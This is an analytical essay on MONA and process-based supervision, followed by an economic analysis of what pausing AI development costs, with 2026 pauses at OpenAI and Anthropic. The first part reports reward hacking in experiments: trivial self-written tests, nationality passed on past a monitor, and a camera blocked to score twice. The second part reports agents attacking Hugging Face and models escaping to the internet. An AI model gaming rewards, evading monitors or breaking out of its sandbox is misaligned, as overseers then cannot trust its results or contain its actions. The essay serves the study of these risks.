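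After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. The MONA agent scored lower than the ordinary agent when each was graded on the tests it had written, but higher on good tests that the researchers had kept back, so switching to MONA did not make the programs worse.

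However, both agents learned from the same weak reward. The researchers had good tests for every problem, and a developer in their position could have trained on them. The experiment does not show how MONA would compare with outcome training on good tests, which Ought's sceptical reader would have recommended.

The second experiment measured how much reward MONA gives up. The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The researchers did not want the agent to use nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that referred to it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly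 that. The ordinary agent scored close to 1 by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor missed.

A lender who looked only at the reward would see that MONA lowered it by about 0.6. The researchers did not consider this a loss, because they thought decisions that ignored nationality were fairer. But MONA could also miss a legitimate pattern in an applicant's finances if the evaluator did not recognise it as useful, because the agent would get no credit for including it in the summary, however much it improved the later decision.

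The third experiment used a computer game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Each box earned 1 point, so cheating earned 2 and playing as intended earned 1, minus a small penalty for each move. The designers also used a score that the agent never saw, which deducted a point for the second box, so cheating scored zero on it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original researchers' published data for a version with neural networks. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of games and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and played as intended in 99.9 per cent.

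The researchers also trained the agent to look several moves ahead in this game. Looking further ahead generally made it better at finishing but also more likely to cheat. When the evaluator's approval was made less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to play well. Developers can therefore choose an intermediate number of moves, giving up some performance for some protection against cheating.

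Farquhar and colleagues built these tests to make reward hacking easy to see, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on an average task. They also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach agents to collude. The agents experimented with collusion but settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA. The language-model tests had only two steps each, so they were much shorter than tasks that take hours. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of myopic training might leave agents unable to plan for the long term, which would make them useless for many jobs.

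The researchers advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025. They expected it to get less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and those models were too weak to do much harm. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discussed the method with readers of a blog post about the paper, one of whom asked why companies had not already adopted it if it produced capable agents. Shah, who worked at one of those companies, would not speculate, but said that no AI lab was so competent that he couldn't suggest improvements, even if it cared only about capability.

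### The price of good approval

MONA moves much of the difficulty from the agent to the evaluator, because approval has to come from someone's judgement of the action itself. Math-Shepherd's automatic labels don't meet this requirement, since they score a step by how later attempts turn out. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar with the loan applications. They based approval of a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, and the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

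The safest evaluator approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself, but this limits the agent to plans she could carry out. In the main experiments, the evaluator only had to recognise a useful action, and she assumed that the agent would do the rest. This allows more plans, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have made. An evaluator could also hire a research team or set up a prediction market, where traders bet on whether a plan will work. That would cost more, and traders might correctly predict a high reward without noticing that the agent would earn it by cheating. If the evaluator instead let the agent finish the real task and rewarded the result, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

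In the box game, Heath replaced the perfect evaluator with simple classifiers that gave approval based on examples of intended play and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the short training could explain both the poor play and the apparent safety.

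Developers can also combine approval with outcomes, as *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) did with agents that edit video. The agents received one reward for good working habits, such as inspecting the video and reflecting on their work, and another for the finished result. When the balance between the two rewards stayed fixed, the score for habits kept rising, but the results got worse after the 30th update. The agents had probably inspected and reflected so much that they used up the interactions allowed for the task.

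The researchers then reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. On three types of task, the average result was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. On a fourth type, the score rose by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome training. Early guidance on process did not reduce performance and may have improved it. But the later updates rewarded only outcomes, so the agents could still learn to cheat, and this schedule would not provide MONA's protection.

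### Strategies an evaluator would reject

In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. AlphaGo had learned from winning and losing, and an evaluator who judged its moves in advance would probably have rated this one poorly. The competitiveness objection to process-based supervision is that agents will miss many such discoveries, while a rival who trains on outcomes can find and sell them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn. They argue that an agent can still outperform people by working faster and on a larger scale, or by explaining a new strategy well enough to convince the evaluator.

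Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks training without outcome rewards would lose far more than the occasional brilliant move. In an example from his 2023 post *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. The audit is the only part of training that gives the agent a reason to advance the design, so the auditor must be able to pick the useful proposal out of a thousand or a million that look just as sensible. Byrnes expects this would require auditors to repeat a substantial part of the project.

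The difference in cost could be large. Suppose training requires 10,000 audits by experts who earn $100 an hour. If each audit takes an hour, the total is $1 million. If an expert must also spend 40 hours learning the project's history before each audit, the total is $41 million.

Byrnes sees a similar problem when an agent needs information. In his example, the agent asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can judge whether she would be unsure in its place, but not whether the agent is actually unsure. Training then rewards requests that seem useful to her, which may not be the ones that would resolve the agent's own confusion. Byrnes concludes that for very advanced AI the alignment tax might be "potentially infinite", meaning the agent could do nothing significant.

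Shah expected a smaller loss on routine work. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the evaluator mistakenly approves a click on the menu, she can see the mistake afterwards and approve going back. He thought the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He also suggested judging perhaps a hundred clicks and keystrokes at a time and letting the evaluator see their immediate effect. This seemed safe to him and would prevent many silly errors. He took no position on how this agent would compare with one that learned from outcomes.

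Both men could be right about their own examples, because booking a table needs far less context than designing an aeroplane. Byrnes thought the tax might be zero or negative for the AI of 2023. He also warned that his argument assumed future AI that learns somewhat like a human brain does over a lifetime, and that it might not apply to language models.

Companies already give up some output by making skilled employees justify their decisions to managers who know less. Byrnes does not find this comparison reassuring, because even a lazy employee cares a little about the result of an email she sends, since she will have to deal with the reply, whereas process-based training rewards an agent only for how the email would look to an auditor before anyone sends it. Farquhar and colleagues give a reason to expect less trouble with language models, which have learned from the writing of people who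 plan and so can plan to some extent without being rewarded for it.

### What an approved step guarantees

Byrnes also doubted that "process-based" had a definite meaning. Under Ought's proposal, people can read every step that an agent prints, but each step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody may have seen. Byrnes wrote that it was "almost a shell game" to call an agent process-based if it thinks for five hours and then proposes one email.

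Byrnes had been responding to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. By Byrnes's account, Karnofsky answered that the agent thinks in a closed environment, without internet access or human contact, and then proposes an action. Auditors judge a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training then adjusts only the thinking done since the agent's previous action. An agent that gained money or influence by improper means would therefore never be rewarded for succeeding, even if nobody understood its thoughts. Byrnes came to agree that this would solve the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding such behaviour, and Shah later confirmed that MONA is the same idea.

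Rewarding each step does not provide this protection if training also gives early steps credit for later rewards. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary agents received the same rewards for each step as the MONA agents, but they still cheated because their training assigned credit this way. If a company says it uses process supervision, a customer or regulator would need to ask how far back its training carries each reward to know whether MONA's protection and loss of performance apply.

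Even with the right kind of training, an agent might develop goals of its own and behave well until it had a chance to pursue them. Karnofsky considered this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes considered it a massive problem and thought process-based training would not make it easier to solve. Developers who accepted the loss of performance (the alignment tax) would gain much more safety if Karnofsky is right than if Byrnes is, because in Byrnes's view they would still need another safety method.

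### Rewarding the reasoning and keeping it informative

The request to train on process has become more complicated since 2022. Reasoning models now write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer or act, and developers can check it for signs of cheating or hidden aims. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that after DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning on results that software can verify became a standard part of training for major model families.

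Rewarding that reasoning for looking good could make the record less reliable, because the model might learn to write what the evaluator likes while something else determines its answer. Experiments have shown that models can learn to evade a monitor while keeping the behaviour it was meant to prevent. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that reward hacking has spread from final answers to the reasoning itself. One alternative is to reward a correct answer only if every step before it is also correct, as in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). But this method needs a reliable way to verify the steps, which most agents' work lacks.

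OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. This could be seen as a refusal by people who want developers to reward good reasoning steps, or as a sensible precaution by people who want the reasoning to stay informative. DeepSeek did reward R1 partly for how its reasoning looked, by training it to keep to one language.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders only partly protects it from their influence. Reinforcement learning strengthens every part of a successful attempt, including the reasoning before the answer, so graders who see only answers can still change how the model reasons.

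Developers could avoid some of the conflict by rewarding the actions an agent proposes and leaving its private reasoning ungraded. MONA allows this because the evaluator needs to judge only the proposed action. But she would then know less about why the agent chose it, and would be more likely to reject a good plan she did not understand. The agent could give her a separate explanation. Farquhar and colleagues permit this but warn that it can make cheating within a single step more likely. Training would reward persuasive explanations whether or not they were true. The evaluator would have to spend time checking them, and the MONA experiments did not measure how much this would add to the cost.

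## Revenue and usage data: how much value waits for newer models

A pause delays whole generations of models, whereas a change of training method makes a model better or worse at particular tasks. The value lost to a pause therefore depends on how much more useful each generation would have been than the last. If usefulness is growing quickly, a six-month delay a few years from now would lose much more value than one today.

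### What a lag costs when value is growing

Let V be the value people get from AI in a year. If it starts at V₀ and grows at a steady rate g, then after t years it is

V(t) = V₀e^(gt)

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is about 1.10 if value triples each year and 0.41 if value grows by half. Now let a measure leave everyone permanently d years behind the baseline path. At time t, people get the value they would otherwise have had d years earlier, V(t − d), which equals V(t)e^(−gd). The loss in each year is the difference between the two:

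V(1 − e^(−gd))

With a six-month lag (d = 0.5), the loss is about 42 per cent of each year's value if value triples yearly, and about 18 per cent if it grows by half yearly.

At a constant growth rate, these shares stay the same, but the dollar amounts grow with V. If value triples yearly and AI is worth $100 billion in the first year, the lag costs $42 billion that year, $127 billion the next and $380 billion the year after.

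Growth may not stay steady, however. For a short lag, the yearly loss is roughly the amount by which AI's annual value would have grown during the lag. If that value rises by $50 billion every year, a six-month lag always costs about $25 billion a year, whether AI as a whole is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. If the value levels off, the yearly loss eventually falls to zero, because people who are six months behind reach the same level. The same delay becomes more expensive over time only if later improvements are worth more than earlier ones.

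### Catching up after a pause

The total loss is finite if developers catch up, but a permanent lag causes losses that add up without limit unless people discount the future (count later losses for less than earlier ones) at a faster rate than value grows.

In a hypothetical case, AI is worth $100 billion a year when a six-month pause begins. That annual value would have tripled each year without the pause, but it stays flat for the six months, and developers then close the six-month gap at an even pace over the next year. The total loss is about $77 billion, most of it during the recovery. If developers stay six months behind, the loss over the same 18 months is about $150 billion, and the following year adds $400 billion. If value grows by half each year instead of tripling, and developers do catch up, the total loss is only $19 billion.

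For the yearly loss to fall, the lag has to shrink at a faster rate than value grows. If value triples every year and the lag halves every year, the yearly loss rises from $42 billion to $72 billion and then $115 billion. If the lag instead halves every six months, the yearly loss falls from $42 billion to $38 billion and then $30 billion, and the total loss over time is finite.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads AI Futures Project, described one way developers could catch up in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026. Companies would keep building data centres while an agreement held AI back. If the agreement broke down, they might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had at that stage, and progress would be faster than before.

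That would shorten the lag for customers, but Kokotajlo considers it a danger, because a faster race could leave the world worse off than no agreement would have. *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal from his group, the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. If the agreement fails, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began. This would prevent much of the catching up that makes a temporary pause cheaper.

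### Growth rates from company revenue

The formula requires a growth rate, and company revenue is the easiest evidence to find. AI companies often publish a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The company itself disclosed about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion for 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

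Revenue for whole quarters is less sensitive to one good month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier. Anthropic's grew 47 per cent from the previous quarter to about $17 billion, after growing more than 140 per cent the quarter before. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

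The table shows what a permanent six-month lag would cost if each of these growth rates continued and revenue were a fair measure of value.

| Revenue figure | Reported growth | Growth factor over a year | Yearly loss from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | Over 140% in three months | Over 33 | Over 83% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | 47% in three months | 4.7 | 54% |
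| Anthropic, August and September | About 9% in two months | 1.7 | 23% |
| Anthropic, October | 14% in one month | 4.9 | 55% |
| OpenAI, year to third quarter | Nearly threefold in a year | Nearly 3 | About 42% |
| OpenAI, October and November | None in two months | 1 | None |

The results range from zero to over 83 per cent, and they depend more on the choice of months than on the choice of formula. The yearly comparison is probably the most useful because it averages out individual releases and large contracts, but even threefold growth can't last long. Kokotajlo notes that extending Anthropic's recent growth would bring its revenue to $10 trillion in two years, which he doesn't expect. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply.

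The two companies also calculate revenue differently. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that a revision partly reflecting different accounting lowered OpenAI's run rate from about $70 billion to $50 billion. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the business shrank by more than a quarter.

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey estimate total AI production in the United States, starting from compute rather than company revenue. They adjust for quality partly by using falling prices for a given level of performance. Spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 per cent in each of 2024 and 2025, and raw computing capacity by more than 200 per cent a year. With those rates, the formula gives losses of at least 35 and 42 per cent respectively for a six-month lag. But these rates measure inputs to AI, and a company can double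 its spending on chips without doubling what customers get from them. The estimate also counts training and research as production, so a training pause would lower it even if customers received the same service.

### Why revenue is not welfare

Revenue leaves out consumer surplus, the benefit customers receive beyond what they pay. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion others use it without paying. OpenAI earns some advertising revenue from the service, but that revenue doesn't measure how much a better model would be worth to those people.

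Human Progress' *Doomslayer July 2026* (2026) recounts the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators have kept only about 2 per cent of the social value of past inventions. Multiplying AI companies' revenue by fifty would not give a sound estimate of AI's benefit, because the 2 per cent refers to what innovators keep, which is closer to profit than to revenue. Multiplying profit by fifty would not work for OpenAI either, since it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

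Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* points out that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for sale, is also bad at measuring the value of new goods. If a free chatbot saves someone an evening of filling in forms, GDP may not change at all.

Revenue can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with better models. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, large price cuts and agents that automate work, but one can't tell from its figures how much each contributed. PYMNTS reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two others in its range. A customer who switches from either of those models to Terra and gets equally good results pays OpenAI half as much for the same work. So OpenAI's flat run rate in October and November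 doesn't prove that the value of its models stopped growing.

Revenue is an even weaker measure of AI's value to society when AI displaces workers. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for AI to do work for which it used to pay an employee $30,000, and the AI uses $20,000 worth of chips, electricity and staff time. If the employee quickly finds another job where she produces $30,000 worth of something else, society is $10,000 better off. If she spends the year unemployed, society is $20,000 worse off, even before counting the harm to her and leaving aside the value of her free time, because it has used $20,000 of resources on work she would have done anyway. The AI company's revenue is $20,000 in both cases, but a delay would forgo the gain in the first and postpone the loss in the second.

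### How much of the growth needs new models

The formula has so far treated all growth in value as something a pause would delay. But people can also get more from models that already exist. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (2026), a forum post from September, Charlie Guthmann asked how much of the benefit a pause would leave. He imagined that everyone had the weights of a model as good as that month's best. During the pause, a team could still:

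- fine-tune the model (adjust its weights with a little more training), using perhaps a hundredth of its original training compute each year
- improve the harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions
- improve the interfaces through which other programs use it
- run it more efficiently in data centres
- build new companies and ways of working around it.

Guthmann wanted to know how much economic and capability growth this world would lose over one year, five years and longer. He wrote that he hadn't seen a great analysis of the question.

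His list suggests splitting the growth rate into two parts. Let m be the part that needs new frontier models, and let the rest come from the activities that a pause would still allow. If those continue at the same rate, the yearly loss becomes

V(1 − e^(−md))

If value triples each year, a six-month lag reduces that value by 42 per cent if all of the growth needs new models, 24 per cent if half of the growth rate does, and 10 per cent if a fifth does. The share that needs new models probably rises as a pause goes on. In the first year, firms might have plenty of unused ideas for existing models, and engineers who would have trained the next model could help carry them out. By the fifth year, many of the good ideas might have run out.

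People who think the losses from delay grow steadily expect m to be large. They argue that each increase in scale automates more of the economy. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, when electricity was one technology among many but most later progress would depend on it. The essay argues that simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold. If so, AI would eventually drive nearly all growth, and pausing it would be like pausing technology as a whole.

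American GDP is about $30 trillion a year. If each year's progress in AI raised it by 1 per cent, every month of lag would cost about $25 billion a year. If the yearly gain were 1 per cent, then 2, then 4, the cost of a month's lag would double each year. The argument therefore holds only if each year's progress is worth more than the previous year's, and automating a larger share of tasks doesn't prove that. The next 1 per cent of work could be worth less than the last, or it could be worth more because it allows a whole job to be done without a person.

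RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* models the second possibility by comparing a world of autonomous agents with one in which AI remains a tool. Across many simulations, the economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A steady advantage of 3.8 points would make an economy only about twice as large in 20 years, so a few simulations with very fast growth probably raise the average. The median advantage was 2.6 points. RAND assumed that developers had solved the safety problems and that the transition brought no major costs, so its result estimates the gain if everything goes well.

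Kokotajlo, by contrast, told 80,000 Hours that even if all progress stopped now, existing models would transform the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. Companies have barely begun to explore what the models can do or what software and businesses they could build on them. Reed, a columnist at Semafor, similarly wrote after reading *AI 2040* that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth, but that the full benefits would require more data centres and other infrastructure.

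Several economists give reasons to expect slow adoption, though not all of them were writing about a pause. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, wrote in Mint in late 2026 that AI might solve a famous problem in mathematics while his own bank still lacked a chatbot that could sort out a transfer. He thinks only a few customers can make full use of the most advanced models. Economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected much more capable AI by 2030 but no dramatic change in the economy, partly because the gains would spread late and unevenly. Charles Jones expects AI capabilities to keep growing very quickly but add only modestly to economic growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

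Surveys of workers suggest that management is one obstacle to using AI. Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) reports that companies and countries with better personnel management use AI more, and that American workers use it more than workers elsewhere. This is a correlation, and well-managed firms may differ in other ways. But if poor management is holding a firm back, getting a better model sooner won't help it much.

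Delaying better models can do harm even when adoption is slow. A hospital might need three years to reorganise its records before it can use any AI agent. If it can begin with today's models, a better one that comes out six months late may still arrive before the hospital is ready, in which case the delay does no harm. But if today's models are too unreliable for the hospital to begin at all, the three years start only when the better model comes out, so every later benefit also arrives six months late. Surveys of how many firms use AI can't distinguish these cases unless researchers also ask the other firms what they are waiting for.

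Even if existing models produce growth, stopping or slowing AI development could still cause a very large loss. Kokotajlo expects much more from future models than from today's. In *AI 2040*, AI as good as the top human experts in nearly every profession arrives in the mid-2030s, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year. A world that stopped at today's models might miss nearly all of that growth. If an economy doubles yearly, even a six-month lag reduces its output by 29 per cent, or about $9 trillion a year at the present size of the American economy.

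This is partly why the two sides misunderstand each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to *AI 2040*, argues that its slow path is much faster than the fast path most opponents of slowing down expect. Compared with their forecasts, the plan sacrifices nothing and brings cures for cancer sooner. It does give up a decade relative to its own forecast of superintelligence in 2030, which its supporters accept because they doubt people would survive the faster path. Combining the opponents' modest growth forecast with the plan's ten-year delay mixes two baselines and produces an estimate of the loss that neither side believes.

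### The price of slightly slower progress

Matt Clancy, an economist who works on grants for innovation at Coefficient Giving, has calculated what a small change in the pace of progress is worth. His essay, *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, is about technological progress in general and doesn't mention AI. He imagines that growth in American income per person rises from the usual 2 per cent to 2.1 per cent for one year, then returns to 2 per cent.

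1. Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1 per cent is worth $90 a year to each person.
2. The gain lasts, because later growth builds on the higher level. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years. For 340 million people, $90 a year over 25 years comes to $765 billion.
3. Life expectancy usually rises by about 0.1 years each year. If medical progress also speeds up by a twentieth, people gain another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days.
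4. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the American government's range, those days are worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion altogether.

The total is about $1.2 trillion. This simple version ignores discounting, changes in population and people not yet born. Clancy also built a calculator, Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026). It projects two paths over 300 years and calculates how much cash paid today would leave people as well off as the faster progress would. Its default settings give the same $1.2 trillion for this example.

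Given a forecast of what AI adds to the economy, the same steps can give the cost of delaying it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) offers a cautious forecast, which assumes that AI spreads through the economy much as comparable technologies did. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. If the first gain builds up evenly over ten years, a six-month lag lowers income by 0.075 per cent, or about $68 a person each year. Over 25 years, that comes to about $575 billion for the United States, not counting any loss to health.

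But Penn Wharton projects that gains will slow after 2035. From then on, the same six-month lag lowers income by less than 0.03 per cent, or about $25 a person at today's incomes, so $575 billion is too high. The yearly cost of a permanent lag falls over time in this forecast, whereas it rises if value triples every year. In the *AI 2040* example, a six-month delay costs $9 trillion a year, several hundred times as much as in this forecast.

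Health could change the result more than income does. Clancy assumes that medical progress speeds up in the same proportion as everything else. If AI did much more for medicine than for the rest of the economy, as Amodei expects, the harm from a delay would come far more from lost years of life than from lost income. The loss of life would be smaller if clinical trials and the training of doctors limited how fast medicine could improve.

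The main objection to using such a figure against a pause is that it leaves out the harm progress can do. Clancy assumes that people broadly share the benefits of progress, though in other work he has modelled the risk that faster science would let someone engineer a pandemic sooner. His own prices show how much the omission could matter. At $282,000 for a year of life, the remaining 40 or so years of an average American life are worth about $11 million, and those of all Americans about $3,800 trillion. A delay that lowered the chance of everyone dying by a thirtieth of a percentage point would therefore be worth more than the $1.2 trillion, but the figure can't be used to tell whether a given delay would do that.

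### Compute growth without a pause

Much of the growth behind the higher estimates came from fast growth in compute, which Epoch AI expects to slow as building times lengthen. A developer can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one or two years to build, and a very large one takes two or three. An investment of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds roughly a year to the time between the decision to invest and the finished product. Investors who want to see the returns on one increase before paying for the next have to wait longer each time.

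Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer waits, Epoch AI expected a company to reach that level around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. If the value of AI grew exactly as fast as compute, a six-month lag would reduce each year's value by about 33 per cent at the faster pace and 19 per cent at the slower one. Value could grow faster than compute, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips.

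The slowdown might not affect training immediately, because developers could keep increasing the compute for their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking it from other uses. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker expected growth to fall somewhat below fivefold a year within about two years because data centres take so long to build. Developers may also find ways to build them faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one or two years.

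Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company is plainly not waiting for the returns on each step before committing to the next. But it expects to incur only about half of that amount by the end of 2030, so the figure doesn't show that anyone can build the data centres faster.

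Politics may slow construction further. Rajan reports that many American political leaders want a pause on approvals for new data centres. He welcomes a construction slowdown because it would lead investors to put less compute into developing models and give regulators and employers time to prepare. He also expects it to make AI more expensive to use, which would discourage firms from replacing employees with it.

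A ban on building data centres would limit the supply of chips for customers, whereas a pause in training would free some for their use. Kokotajlo's forecast of 20 years of change from existing models assumes that companies will be allowed to keep building data centres to run them, so it offers little reassurance about the cost of a ban.

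## The pauses of 2026, company accounts and share prices

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed some of their training in 2026, so outsiders can observe part of what a pause costs. Both companies described what they stopped, but neither published an estimate of what it lost. The halts were short and mostly affected one company at a time.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that the company could check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards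 worked. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The halt also affected research that involved no training. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the models could execute code or reach the internet, then let this work resume one job at a time. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure systems, and safety research had priority. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. The halt may only have brought some of that expense forward, since a company whose models can break into other companies' computers would eventually have needed better security.

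The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* describes this simply as 20 per cent more computing power, which a reader could mistake for an increase across the whole company. If monitored inference used a quarter of a developer's compute, the monitoring would raise the total by 5 per cent.

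OpenAI halted again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its own internal use of them. Both resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the halt, teams of agents tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. Users of that software gained a little from the halt, although OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without stopping training.

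Together the two halts stopped the training of OpenAI's newest models for about 25 days. If every later model came out 25 days late, the formula for a permanent lag would give a loss of about 7 per cent of each year's value if value triples yearly, and under 3 per cent if it grows by half. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any release date moved by that much. Engineers could prepare data and plan later runs while training was stopped, and the company could give the delayed runs more chips afterwards.

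Customers are more likely to notice a cancelled release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra that month. A firm that only needed invoices processed may have lost nothing, but one with harder work had to keep using an older model. That firm's loss is probably smaller than the difference in the two models' test scores suggests, because a model that does things nobody authorised needs more supervision and can make expensive mistakes.

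### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic's longest delay of the year involved a model that it could have sold. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote on X that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic had already paid for most of the training, but it gave up four months of sales, and customers went without the model during that time.

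In the summer Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning after its models gained access to outside computer systems during tests. The pause lasted several weeks and covered only the higher-risk environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks), according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that stops only its riskiest training loses less than one that stops all training, but it may fall behind in the skills that models learn in the riskier environments.

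On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to the next model's pretraining. The run had not begun, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* had described the delay in October as a pause in training. The delay may last longer than six weeks if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better. This second measure affects customers sooner but attracted less notice.

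*Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic kept releasing other products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A model whose pretraining moved from November to January would have earned nothing in 2026 even without the delay, so the cost of that delay can't appear in the year's accounts.

The accounts also don't show the cost of moving staff to security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the dozens of technical employees Anthropic moved first came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The more than 100 who are following them include senior technical leaders. If the two groups total 150 people and each costs $1 million a year, that is $150 million, a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual spending on compute for development. But Anthropic would pay these people whatever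 they worked on, and the progress it gives up could be worth far more than their pay if good researchers are scarcer than chips. The security work has so far included finding and fixing more than 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems.

Mathur also reports Amodei's estimate that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of the American lead over China. A short delay by one company therefore threatens its own position much more than its country's.

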